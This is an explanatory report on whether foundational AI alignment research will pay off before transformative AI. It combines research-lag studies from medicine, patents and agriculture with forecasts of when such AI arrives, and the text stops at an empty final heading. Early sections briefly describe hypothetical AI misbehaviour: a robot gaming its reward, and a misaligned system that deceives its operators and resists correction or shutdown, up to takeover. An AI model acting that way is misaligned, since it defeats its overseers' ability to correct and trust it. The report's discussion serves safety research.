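# Will foundational AI alignment research pay off in time? Combining research lags with forecasts of transformative AI

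## Why the time research takes matters for AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, uses a simpler working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Research often takes a decade or more to go from first results to practical use, and AI powerful enough to change civilisation may arrive sooner than that. The alignment research that began in the 2010s may therefore not be ready when people need it.

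Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward when the office is free of mess. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. It might also knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it and the reward doesn't mention vases. In each case the robot works properly, but the goal its designers wrote down leaves out most of what they cared about.

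If an office robot's reward is wrong, somebody notices and rewrites it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worry that this remedy will fail for systems smarter than their operators. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent that lets people change its goal will usually not achieve the old one. Such a system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

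The term "alignment" has since taken on other meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses: an AI system that reliably does the task its user sets, one that does not worsen harmful trends in society, and one that does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject, with AI takeover as the extreme case. These can conflict. For example, training a chatbot to make fewer false statements is alignment in the first sense, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. Timing matters most for the worry about takeover, the term's original concern, because a company can patch an unreliable chatbot after release but may get no second attempt with a system that can stop people from changing it.

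### What makes some of this work foundational

Foundational alignment work is research into the principles of making AI systems pursue intended goals, rather than fixes for a current product. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because a calculating machine takes steps that follow necessarily, and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which treats the game as a branching tree of moves and replies and works backwards from the final positions. The whole tree is far too large to build, so Shannon's description was not a practical program. But it specified exactly what problem a chess program has to solve, and without it an engineer would struggle to explain why any particular shortcut ought to work.

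Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for intelligent agents in general. They concede that in many fields application came before theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

AI companies distinguish foundational from practical work partly by how long it takes, though the line is blurry. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates "anytime" mitigations, which a developer can apply to its systems when needed, from foundational explorations that could take many years to bear fruit. The paper acknowledges that foundational work may bring greater safety benefits, but leaves it out of scope because powerful AI might arrive before the end of the decade, and a developer would then need mitigations it could put in place. This choice reflects the research lag, the years from the start of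 a line of research to its first practical use, more than the quality of the ideas.

### The programmes of the 2010s

The agent foundations agenda came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, released it on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It aimed to develop a theory of agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. One of its open problems was to find a set of preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein started from the assumption that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was the larger risk.

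*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016 and aimed to turn worries about accidents into experiments that researchers could run on the machine learning of the day. It set five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their rewards, supervising behaviour that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. This programme is the least foundational of the group by design, because Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

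Learning from human preferences dates from June 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) showed how to teach a system a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

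Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside neural networks. Because developers train these networks rather than program them, they cannot simply read how the networks work. *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017, is a convenient marker for the field's start. It describes a method that adjusts an image of random noise step by step until the image strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The result gives a picture of what that part responds to.

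Debate (May 2018) and amplification (October 2018) both aim at tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for competing answers while a human picks the winner. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but can watch two experts play on from that move and count the score at the end. The proposal relies on lying in a debate being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues hope is true but treat as something to test.

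*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the slightly stronger system. The first experiments used small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written procedure in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real problems this way.

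These start dates are conventions. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human feedback going back to 2009, and Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, dates the early era of work on the inner mechanisms of networks to 2014 to 2020. If we assume an unfinished programme will take 20 years in all, moving its start from 2017 back to 2014 also makes its expected completion three years earlier.

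### Why a late result is worth less

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives several rough markers: AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because it matters most for planning. People would generally want their plans to pay off before it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted.

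That applies to almost any long project, but alignment also needs to happen during training, according to Irving and colleagues, because a system's behaviour and incentives are difficult to repair afterwards. A principle that researchers discover in 2045 does nothing for a system trained in 2035 unless people can still retrain or replace that system. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes interpretability as being in a race for this reason. In his essay, he bets strongly that it will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he fears that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as early as 2026 or 2027.

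Alignment research that is half finished when transformative AI arrives will still have done some good because, as Amodei points out, every partial advance helps. People might also hand the unfinished research to the AI systems themselves. Soares and Fallenstein allow for this, provided that people can trust the systems' work, but alignment research is supposed to supply the grounds for that trust. Treating late work as worthless is therefore a simplification, and a somewhat pessimistic one.

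### Reasoning with uncertain dates

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how long a particular line of research will take to reach use, so a calculation has to represent both as probability distributions, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. In an invented example, a quarter of the lines of research that reach use do so within 8 years, a quarter take 8 to 15 years, a quarter take 15 to 30, and the rest take longer than 30, a few of them more than 60.

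The median is the value with half the probability on each side, here 15 years. The interquartile range, here 8 to 30 years, covers the middle half of the probability and measures how spread out the possibilities are. The distribution is lopsided. Its middle half extends 7 years below the median and 15 years above it, and the slowest cases take decades longer still. This long, thin stretch of late outcomes, called the right tail, pulls the average well above the median, which is one reason a single "typical" figure can mislead. A distribution of this kind for research is called a lag distribution. A forecaster's probabilities for the possible dates of transformative AI form an arrival distribution, and most of those that Ord collects also have a long right tail.

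Ord uses such a forecast to decide whether a book is still worth writing. A book takes about 5 years to have a real effect: the author plans it, finds a publisher and writes it, the publisher brings it out, and a year or more passes before enough people have read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within those 5 years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth some amount V when it is in time and nothing when it is late, its expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added up) is

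0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 × V.

With a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline, or 85% if a late book still kept a quarter of its value. Ord's point is that this loss is smaller than the phrase "it might come too late" suggests, and is seldom enough by itself to make a good project not worth doing. Ord also doubted there would be time for an earlier book, *The Precipice*, but there was.

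The 80% does not carry over to alignment research, because the example treats the 5 years as fixed and a research lag is uncertain. A fixed time is reasonable for a book, since the author and the publisher control most of the steps. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so a project that starts in 2026 and takes 12 years has an even chance of being in time. If a project is equally likely to take 5 years or 12, its chance is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%. (This calculation is an illustration and is not Ord's.) In general, the chance of being in time is the probability that the start date plus the research lag falls before the arrival of transformative AI, given that the work reaches use at all. A finished book nearly always appears, but many promising lines of research never reach practical use. The share that do, the success fraction, has to be accounted for separately.

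The lag for foundational research is much longer than 5 years, and measured lags are commonly a decade or more. Programmes from the 2010s have a head start. If the lag is 20 years, work from 2014 would be ready in 2034 and work from 2018 in 2038, while a project begun in 2026 would not be ready until 2046.

The most theoretical work faces a further difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein want to know precisely what problem an aligned system should solve, and why a given practical system can be expected to solve it. Theorists could start on the first question in 2014, but Soares and Fallenstein write that the second must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems are being developed. Part of the research therefore can't start until the deadline is already close.

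## How long research has taken to reach practical use

Most measurements of research lags come from medicine, where regulators must approve new drugs and each approval leaves a dated record. Other studies rely on patents, farm output or surveys of companies. The typical lags in all these studies range from about 7 years to more than 40. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted as the start and end of the lag, so it helps to know how they got each number before using it.

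Nearly all of this work consists of backward studies, which start from successful applications and trace them back to their origins. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps's 1976 study of heart and lung medicine is an early example. A forward study follows a set of research results from publication and counts the failures too. Backward studies are easier because the successful drugs are already known, but they can't show how much research never led to an application.

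### Treatments traced back to their origins

The best-known backward study is *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou, Gouvias and Ioannidis. It covered treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed were effective. For each treatment, the team counted the years from the first publication or patent describing how to make or isolate the substance to the earliest highly cited article. The median was 24 years, with an interquartile range of 14 to 44. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon and researcher, quotes the results at length on Science-Based Medicine.

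The start and end points of this measurement only approximate those of the research lag. A highly cited article shows that doctors have noticed a treatment, but some patients will have received it earlier. The starting point is imprecise because chemists sometimes make a substance long before anyone considers it as a treatment, and sometimes long after the biology that suggested it. When the team instead measured from the first description of any drug in the same class, the median rose to 27 years and the interquartile range to 21 to 50 years.

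The median lag was 44 years for influential claims that later studies contradicted or weakened, against 17 for those that held up or that nobody had challenged. The team attributes the difference to the many failed claims that concerned old substances. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades when observational studies in the 1990s reported that they had implausibly large effects on survival. The 44-year figure therefore mostly reflects new claims about existing substances rather than steady development.

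This makes 17 years arguably the better estimate for medical research that works, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody knows at the outset which claims will hold up. Even among the claims that did, the lag varied widely, from 4 to 50 years according to Gorski. As an example, Gorski cites Judah Folkman's 1971 proposal to treat tumours by stopping the growth of the blood vessels that feed them. Doctors didn't have a drug that did this until about 30 years later, and other researchers had suspected that blood vessels mattered to tumours decades before Folkman.

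McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started the clock earlier. They took the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014 and asked when research had taken off on each drug's target, usually the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. Rather than choose a founding paper for each target, they counted publications. The number of papers on a target typically creeps up, then grows roughly exponentially, then slows. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of that number:

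log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the total number of papers by year t, L is the total at which the curve levels off, r sets how fast it rises, and t₀ is its midpoint. Research on the target "initiates" where the curve bends upwards most sharply and becomes "established" where it bends downwards most sharply. These points fall 1.32/r years before and after the midpoint. At the first, log N has reached about 21% of its final value, and at the second about 79%. So for a target that eventually collects 10,000 papers, the clock would start at about the 7th paper, and the research would count as established at about the 1,400th. (This example is an illustration worked out from the formula.)

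The curve fitted research on the targets of 102 drugs. The median start year for that research was 1974, and the median time from start to approval was 36 years. Most of that time passed before clinical trials began. Research on the target took 25 years to become established, while the median time from the first clinical trial to approval was only 8 years. No drug was approved before research on its target had become established, but McNamee and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that immature research causes drugs to fail.

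There are two reasons to think that 36 years overstates the time to first use. The first is that the curve dates the start of research early. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, acts on a protein discovered in the 1980s, but the curve puts the start at 1976, when geneticists were still searching for the rough location of the faulty gene. McNamee and colleagues found that the curve's start dates were on average 12 years earlier than those of Eder and colleagues, who used the first paper to describe each target or lead compound. Eder and colleagues found a median lag to approval of 22 years.

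The other reason is that 49 of the 102 drugs were follow-on products, which came after another drug of the same kind. Patients had already benefited from the research before these drugs won approval. The median start date was 1968 for the follow-on drugs and 1978 for the first of their kind, so the follow-on drugs raise the overall lag.

*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) used a similar method and found an average of 44 years for cancer drugs. It also lists other researchers' estimates, which are much shorter, at 17 to 24 years from public funding of basic research to approval.

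### Promising papers followed forwards

All of these drugs reached patients. The main evidence on research that didn't is *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), an earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major basic science journals and found 101 articles that clearly stated that their technology could lead to a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each technology by October 2002.

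By then, 27 of the 101 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. Of those 27, 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those treatments extensively.

The success fraction is therefore about 5% if a licence counts as use and about 1% if only wide use counts. The 5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only five successes out of 101. A standard 95% interval, calculated here from the study's counts rather than reported in the study, runs from roughly 2% to 11%.

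The follow-up lasted 19 to 23 years, which is shorter than the 24-year median from the backward study, so some of the 101 technologies may have succeeded later. The most likely are the 22 that had reached a trial but had not been licensed. If half of all eventual successes were still to come, the success fraction would double to about 10%. It probably would not rise much further, because most of the failures seem to have dropped out early, and technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one.

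Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing. Research moved to clinical testing about eight times as fast when one of the paper's authors worked for a company (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). The study can't separate the effect of company scientists from selection, since companies presumably put their people on projects that already look close to a product.

The study counted single papers, and a 5% chance for a paper does not imply a 5% chance for a research programme, which produces many papers and may need only a few of them to work out. If a programme contained 20 results, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching use, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. The real figure would be lower because results within a programme tend to succeed or fail together, and one useful result may be far from what the programme set out to do.

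### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

People in health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and found that three sources arrive at 17 years by measuring different things.

Balas and Boren tried to estimate the total time from original research to routine use by adding up averages from separate studies of different stages. One of those studies had found a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and Morris and colleagues calculate that using the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced citations back through four generations of papers. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for feeding through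 a vein, and 17 years for each of the other three. These figures measure the time between papers and exclude the time from the last paper to use in hospitals. For the time a drug takes to get from discovery to market, Wratschko gave an average of 12 years and an upper limit of 17.

So the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may come partly from the records. Citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure and brings the averages closer together.

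Another 17-year figure comes from research on the economic value of British medical research. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) explains that this figure is the average age of all the research that clinical guidelines cite. Guidelines cite recent trials as well as laboratory work from decades ago, so the average is shorter than the time from the first discovery. The estimated economic return depends on the lag. The health gains from British heart research amount to a return of 9% a year with a 17-year lag, 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

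Hanney and colleagues then measured whole timelines in seven case studies of heart disease and mental health. Each timeline ran from when a clearly defined treatment or policy was selected for testing to when the UK began to introduce it nationally. Every case took longer than 17 years. The quickest, at 18 years, was services that give people with schizophrenia help early. Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, took 20 years, and amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, took 23. Screening for dangerous swellings of the main artery in the abdomen took 26. The slowest was cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, which took 48 years for schizophrenia and 49 for depression.

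National introduction comes well after first use, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with research. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, was delayed because the health service did not have enough trained therapists. Hanney and colleagues concede that their choice of starting point is "to some extent arbitrary" and that it has a large effect on the total lag.

Hanney and colleagues do not treat all of this time as wasted. Some of the arterial swellings that screening finds would never have burst, and the operation to repair them is risky, so it took a large trial to find out whether screening does more good than harm. But an urgent enough need can shorten even the testing. In one study they cite, HIV drugs had the shortest development times of any group, because the US regulator let companies apply for approval of almost all of them before finishing large trials.

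Practical use can also come before evidence of benefit. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without any evidence that it helped. A study that measures the lag only up to first use would count lidocaine as a quick success.

### Patents that cite research

Patent citations can be used to measure lags outside medicine. US patent applicants must disclose earlier work relevant to their inventions, including research papers, so the date of each cited paper can be compared with the date of the patent. *The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, used these citations to link 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles.

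They also followed chains of citations. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from the patent, a paper which that paper cites is two steps away, and so on. Papers one step away were 6.66 years older than the patent on average, and papers six steps away were 19.62 years older, so each extra step added an average of about 2.6 years.

The distance between papers and patents differs a lot between fields, and it was greatest in mathematics. Even in computer science, a fairly practical field, patents directly cited only 42% of the papers that had any connection to a patent. The rest had an influence only through other papers. The average of 6.66 years covers only papers that inventors used directly, so it is probably too short for basic research.

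*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines patent citations of research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design better ways to use them. It covers 23,432 papers from the field's four leading conferences between 1980 and 2018, and almost 70,000 citations of them in US patents. On average, a cited paper was 10.5 years older than the patent citing it, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.8 years. The study repeats the calculation for leading conferences in other parts of computer science.

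| Field | Share of papers that a patent has cited | Average lag to the citing patent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 20.1% | 10.5 years |
| Computer vision | 25% | 10 years |
| Natural language processing | 11% | 13 years |
| Artificial intelligence (general conferences) | 5% | 17 years |

The first column of figures is a rough success rate, though by a lenient standard. For comparison, patents cite about 1.5% of papers in science overall and 7.7% in biomedicine. Even within human-computer interaction, the share depends on the type of work. Patents later cited 60 to 80% of the 1990 to 2010 papers from the conference for new interfaces and software, while theory papers were much more common among papers not cited by patents. Cao and colleagues point out that theory can influence an invention indirectly, which a count of direct citations would miss.

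The 10.5-year average counts every citation, including repeat citations of famous old papers. Patents have cited one 1985 paper, on a tablet that could sense several touches at once, 708 times. The first citation is a better guide to the time to first use. It came after 7.5 years on average, but this figure is too low because recent papers have either been cited quickly or not been cited yet. Among papers from before 2000, which had at least 18 years to be cited, the first citation took an average of 10.4 years.

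Cao and colleagues also found that the median lag had grown, from about 5 years for patents in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014. They suggest that research and industry may be poorly connected. At least part of the increase, however, comes from the range of their data. The papers they studied begin in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could not cite one more than 9 years old, while later patents could cite older papers.

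In 2018 the lag was below 6.3 years when an inventor was also an author of the cited paper, and above 14.6 years when the research was other people's. This fits the effect of company authors in medicine. Research seems to reach use sooner when someone who did it also tries to apply it, although here too people may choose to patent the work that is nearest to a product.

A patent does not mean that an invention is in use. Companies patent many things they never sell, and a product can arrive long after the idea behind it. The first computer mouse dates from 1965 but became popular only in the 1990s, and multi-touch screens took 22 years to get from a 1985 paper to a mass-market product. Researchers can also put a method into use without a patent, for instance by releasing free software. Patent lags are therefore more useful for comparing fields than for predicting when a particular piece of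 research will be ready.

### Farming and industry

Agricultural economists work with some of the longest time spans, but they measure how long research affects production as well as how long it takes to reach farms. In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) describe what happens after a government funds farm research. At first nothing changes on farms, because the researchers are still working. Then farmers begin to adopt the results, and the effect on production grows. Eventually the effect fades as newer crops and machines replace the old ones and as pests adapt.

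To estimate the pattern, Alston and colleagues compared productivity in US states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on agricultural research and advice to farmers since 1890. Models of this type assume that productivity in year t depends on a stock of knowledge K, which is a weighted sum of past research spending R:

K(t) = b₀ × R(t) + b₁ × R(t − 1) + b₂ × R(t − 2) + …

The weight b₁₀, for example, gives the effect of money spent 10 years ago. In a 2025 model by Wang, Alston and Pardey, the weights extend over 50 years and follow a gamma curve, which rises to a single peak and then declines more gradually. Research spending raises productivity most at the age where the curve peaks.

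That peak comes later than first use. Suppose a new wheat variety takes 12 years to develop, a few farmers plant it immediately, and it covers the most land 13 years later. The research lag is 12 years, but the variety has its largest effect on production in year 25. The first few farmers would barely show up in a productivity model.

Alston and colleagues argue that some effects of research never quite disappear, so any cut-off is an approximation, and a 50-year model does not show that farm research takes 50 years. They also criticize economists for usually imposing a lag without testing it, and often one that is too short. The farming evidence shows that most of the benefit can arrive long after the first use. If a technique is only valuable once nearly everyone has adopted it, the time to first use is too optimistic an estimate of when it will pay off.

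Edwin Mansfield's 1991 study of American industry is at the other extreme. According to the review by Morris and colleagues, it found a lag of about 7 years between academic research and commercialisation for manufactured products, including drugs, from 1975 to 1985. Mansfield cited Gellman's earlier estimate of 7.2 years for 1953 to 1973.

This lag may be short largely because of how the sample was chosen. Later accounts say the study covered only products that depended on academic research from the previous 15 years. If so, the average excluded all longer lags, however common they were. The same rule would have removed nearly three quarters of the treatments in the 2008 medical study, where only a quarter took less than 14 years. Mansfield's result would then be a poor estimate of how long research takes in general, because it would cover only academic work that industry used within 15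 years.

### Biases that most of the studies share

Except for the study of 101 promising papers and the shares of papers that Cao and colleagues report, this evidence covers only research that reached practical use. That can be reasonable, because research that never reaches use has no lag to measure. But a median lag of 24 years doesn't mean that a line of research has an even chance of being in use after 24 years. If 1 in 20 lines ever reaches use, and half of those take more than 24 years, the chance that a given line is in use after 24 years is 2.5%.

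Starting from famous successes adds more uncertainty. The 2008 study required 1,000 citations, and Hanney and colleagues chose cases where they expected to make progress. The studies don't show whether important treatments take longer than ordinary ones, perhaps because they are more novel, or less time, perhaps because more people work on them.

Leaving out unfinished work biases the measured lags downwards. Suppose that a line of research starts every year from 2000 to 2019, and that each is equally likely to take 5 years or 25. Someone who collects the successes in 2020 will find only 5-year lags, although the true average is 15 years. The same effect appears in Cao and colleagues' data on first citations, where the average lag is 7.5 years for all papers and 10.4 for the older ones.

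Growth in a field also makes the average lag look shorter, even in a backward study that covers a long period. Suppose half of a field's research takes 10 years to reach use, half takes 30, and the amount of research doubles every decade. Four times as much research began 10 years ago as 30 years ago, so 80% of the products that appear this year will have a lag of 10 years, and the average lag will look like 14 years instead of 20. Growth on this scale is not unusual in computing. The largest of the four conferences that Cao and colleagues studied grew from 74 papers in 1982 to 1,200 in 2018.

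The choice of start date can change the measured lag by more than a decade. This is clearest in the studies of approved drugs, which all stop at about the same event. Eder and colleagues measured 22 years, starting from a paper that described the target or the drug. McNamee and colleagues studied a partly overlapping group of drugs and measured 36 years, starting from when research on the target took off. Later reviewers attribute average lags of 19, 25 and 28 years to Cockburn and Henderson's research on important drugs, and each describes the starting point a little differently.

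Anyone who applies these lags to a new field has to date its start the same way as the study that supplied the lag. The alignment programmes of the 2010s are dated from their founding publications, so the closest match is the studies that also start from an identifiable first publication, with medians of 22 and 24 years. McNamee and colleagues' 36 years include early groundwork done before such a publication, so adding them to the publication date would count the groundwork twice.

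## Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

Lag studies measure past events, but transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so its date has to be forecast. Some forecasters survey experts and others build models that extend current trends, but nearly all ultimately rely on judgement. Their answers differ by decades, partly because they forecast different milestones.

### What researchers expected in 2016

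A survey can ask how likely transformative AI is to arrive by a given year, such as 2050, or by which year it has a given chance of arriving, such as 50%. A few answers of either kind are enough to fit a smooth curve for each person, and averaging the curves gives an arrival distribution for the whole group.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. MIRI's assumption that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away was therefore ordinary at the time.

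The answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Asking for probabilities instead of dates also changed the results a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that most experts haven't thought much about the question.

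Forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2016. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites a graph of forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. The average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

### How a model produces an arrival distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. His group's model starts from estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. This length, counted in the time a skilled person would need, has been growing roughly exponentially. The group extends the trend to forecast when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human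 software engineers than stop using it. The model then estimates how much longer it will take for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Many of the model's inputs are guesses. Nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to handle to work as an automated coder, or whether each doubling of that length will be easier than the last. The model therefore runs many times, each time with values drawn at random from the range a forecaster finds plausible. Each run produces an arrival date, and the share of runs with a date by 2030 is the model's probability of arrival by 2030.

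The guesses matter a lot. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, replacing accelerating growth in task length with steady exponential growth delayed the automated coder's forecast arrival by 5 years, to 2034. Two people who use the same model can also disagree. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030.

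Forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

In August 2026 the group added a method simple enough to work through by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that this factor minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a current factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a factor of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

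log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028.

Even the current factor is uncertain. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself considers too low, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time matters at least as much, because a doubling time of 10 months would delay the automated coder to early 2030. (These dates are calculated here from the published inputs.)

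### Why the median is not enough

Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it in March 2026, had a median of 2030. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on arrival within one year and a 10% chance on it taking more than 25 years. Ord thinks most people who hear "4 years" take it to mean between 3 and 5, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

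The median also omits the spread of a forecast, which is needed to compare the forecast with research lags. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2035, but one is sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2033 and 2037, while the other sees a 25% chance that it arrives after 2050. A project that finishes in 2045 is certainly too late under the first forecast but has at least a 25% chance of finishing in time under the second.

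Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution over arrival dates because well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that the others, many of whom are very unsure themselves, are very unlikely to have the better view. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they made their own forecast partly because the opinions of people who have barely studied the question deserve little weight. But that is a better argument for a different median than for a narrow range, since Kokotajlo's own distribution covers decades.

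### The early and broad forecasts as lumps of probability

The calculations in later sections use Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast as the early forecast and Ord's own as the broad forecast. To simplify the arithmetic, they replace each smooth curve with six lumps of probability, each of which treats a whole period as a single date. The lumps are this report's approximation, based on the figures in Ord's essay, and neither forecaster published them.

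For the early forecast, Ord gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, which adds up to 76% by January 2037. Together with the figures above, this gives cumulative probabilities of 10%, 27%, 50%, 76% and 90%. Each lump is the difference between one of these probabilities and the one before. For example, the lump between the median and January 2037 is 76% − 50% = 26%.

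| Probability | Period | Date in the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to early 2027 | 2027 |
| 17% | Early 2027 to the end of 2028 | 2028.5 |
| 23% | 2029 to the median in 2030 | 2030 |
| 26% | The median to January 2037 | 2033.5 |
| 14% | January 2037 to 2051 | 2043 |
| 10% | After 2051 | 2061 |

Most of the dates are near the middle of their periods. The 2043 date is slightly before the middle because the probability is declining by then, and 2061 is a guess because the figures don't show how far the last 10% extends.

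In the broad forecast, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years of March 2026, about 20% within 5 years, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years.

| Probability | Period | Date in the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 2029 | 2028 |
| 10% | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 |
| 30% | 2031 to 2038 | 2034.5 |
| 20% | 2038 to about 2055 | 2044 |
| 20% | About 2055 to 2126 | 2074 |
| 10% | After 2126 | 2146 |

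Ord gives no figures between 2038 and 2126, a period that holds 40% of the probability, so this part needs an assumption about the curve's shape. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has the right kind of long tail. If the median wait is 12 years and the 90th percentile is 100, the wait at any percentile is

12 × e^(1.65z) years,

where z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. At the 60th percentile z is 0.25 and the wait is about 18 years, which gives 2044. At the 80th percentile z is 0.84 and the wait is about 48 years, which gives 2074. These percentiles are the midpoints of the two 20% lumps. The same curve fits badly before the median, where it would put the 10% point at about 1.4 years instead of 3, so the earlier lumps follow Ord's figures directly.

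The average date of the early lumps is 2035, 5 years after the median. The average for the broad lumps is 2054, 16 years after the median. Much of that gap comes from the position of the last lump, which will rarely affect whether research is in time, since nearly all research that is ever used would be in use well before 2126.

By December 2026, nearly nine months after the March forecasts, no AI yet matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Strictly, a forecaster should remove the probability assigned to those months and scale up the rest. But even removing the whole first lump of the early forecast would raise each of the other lumps by only about a ninth, so the calculations use the original lumps.

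### A panel that expects a later date

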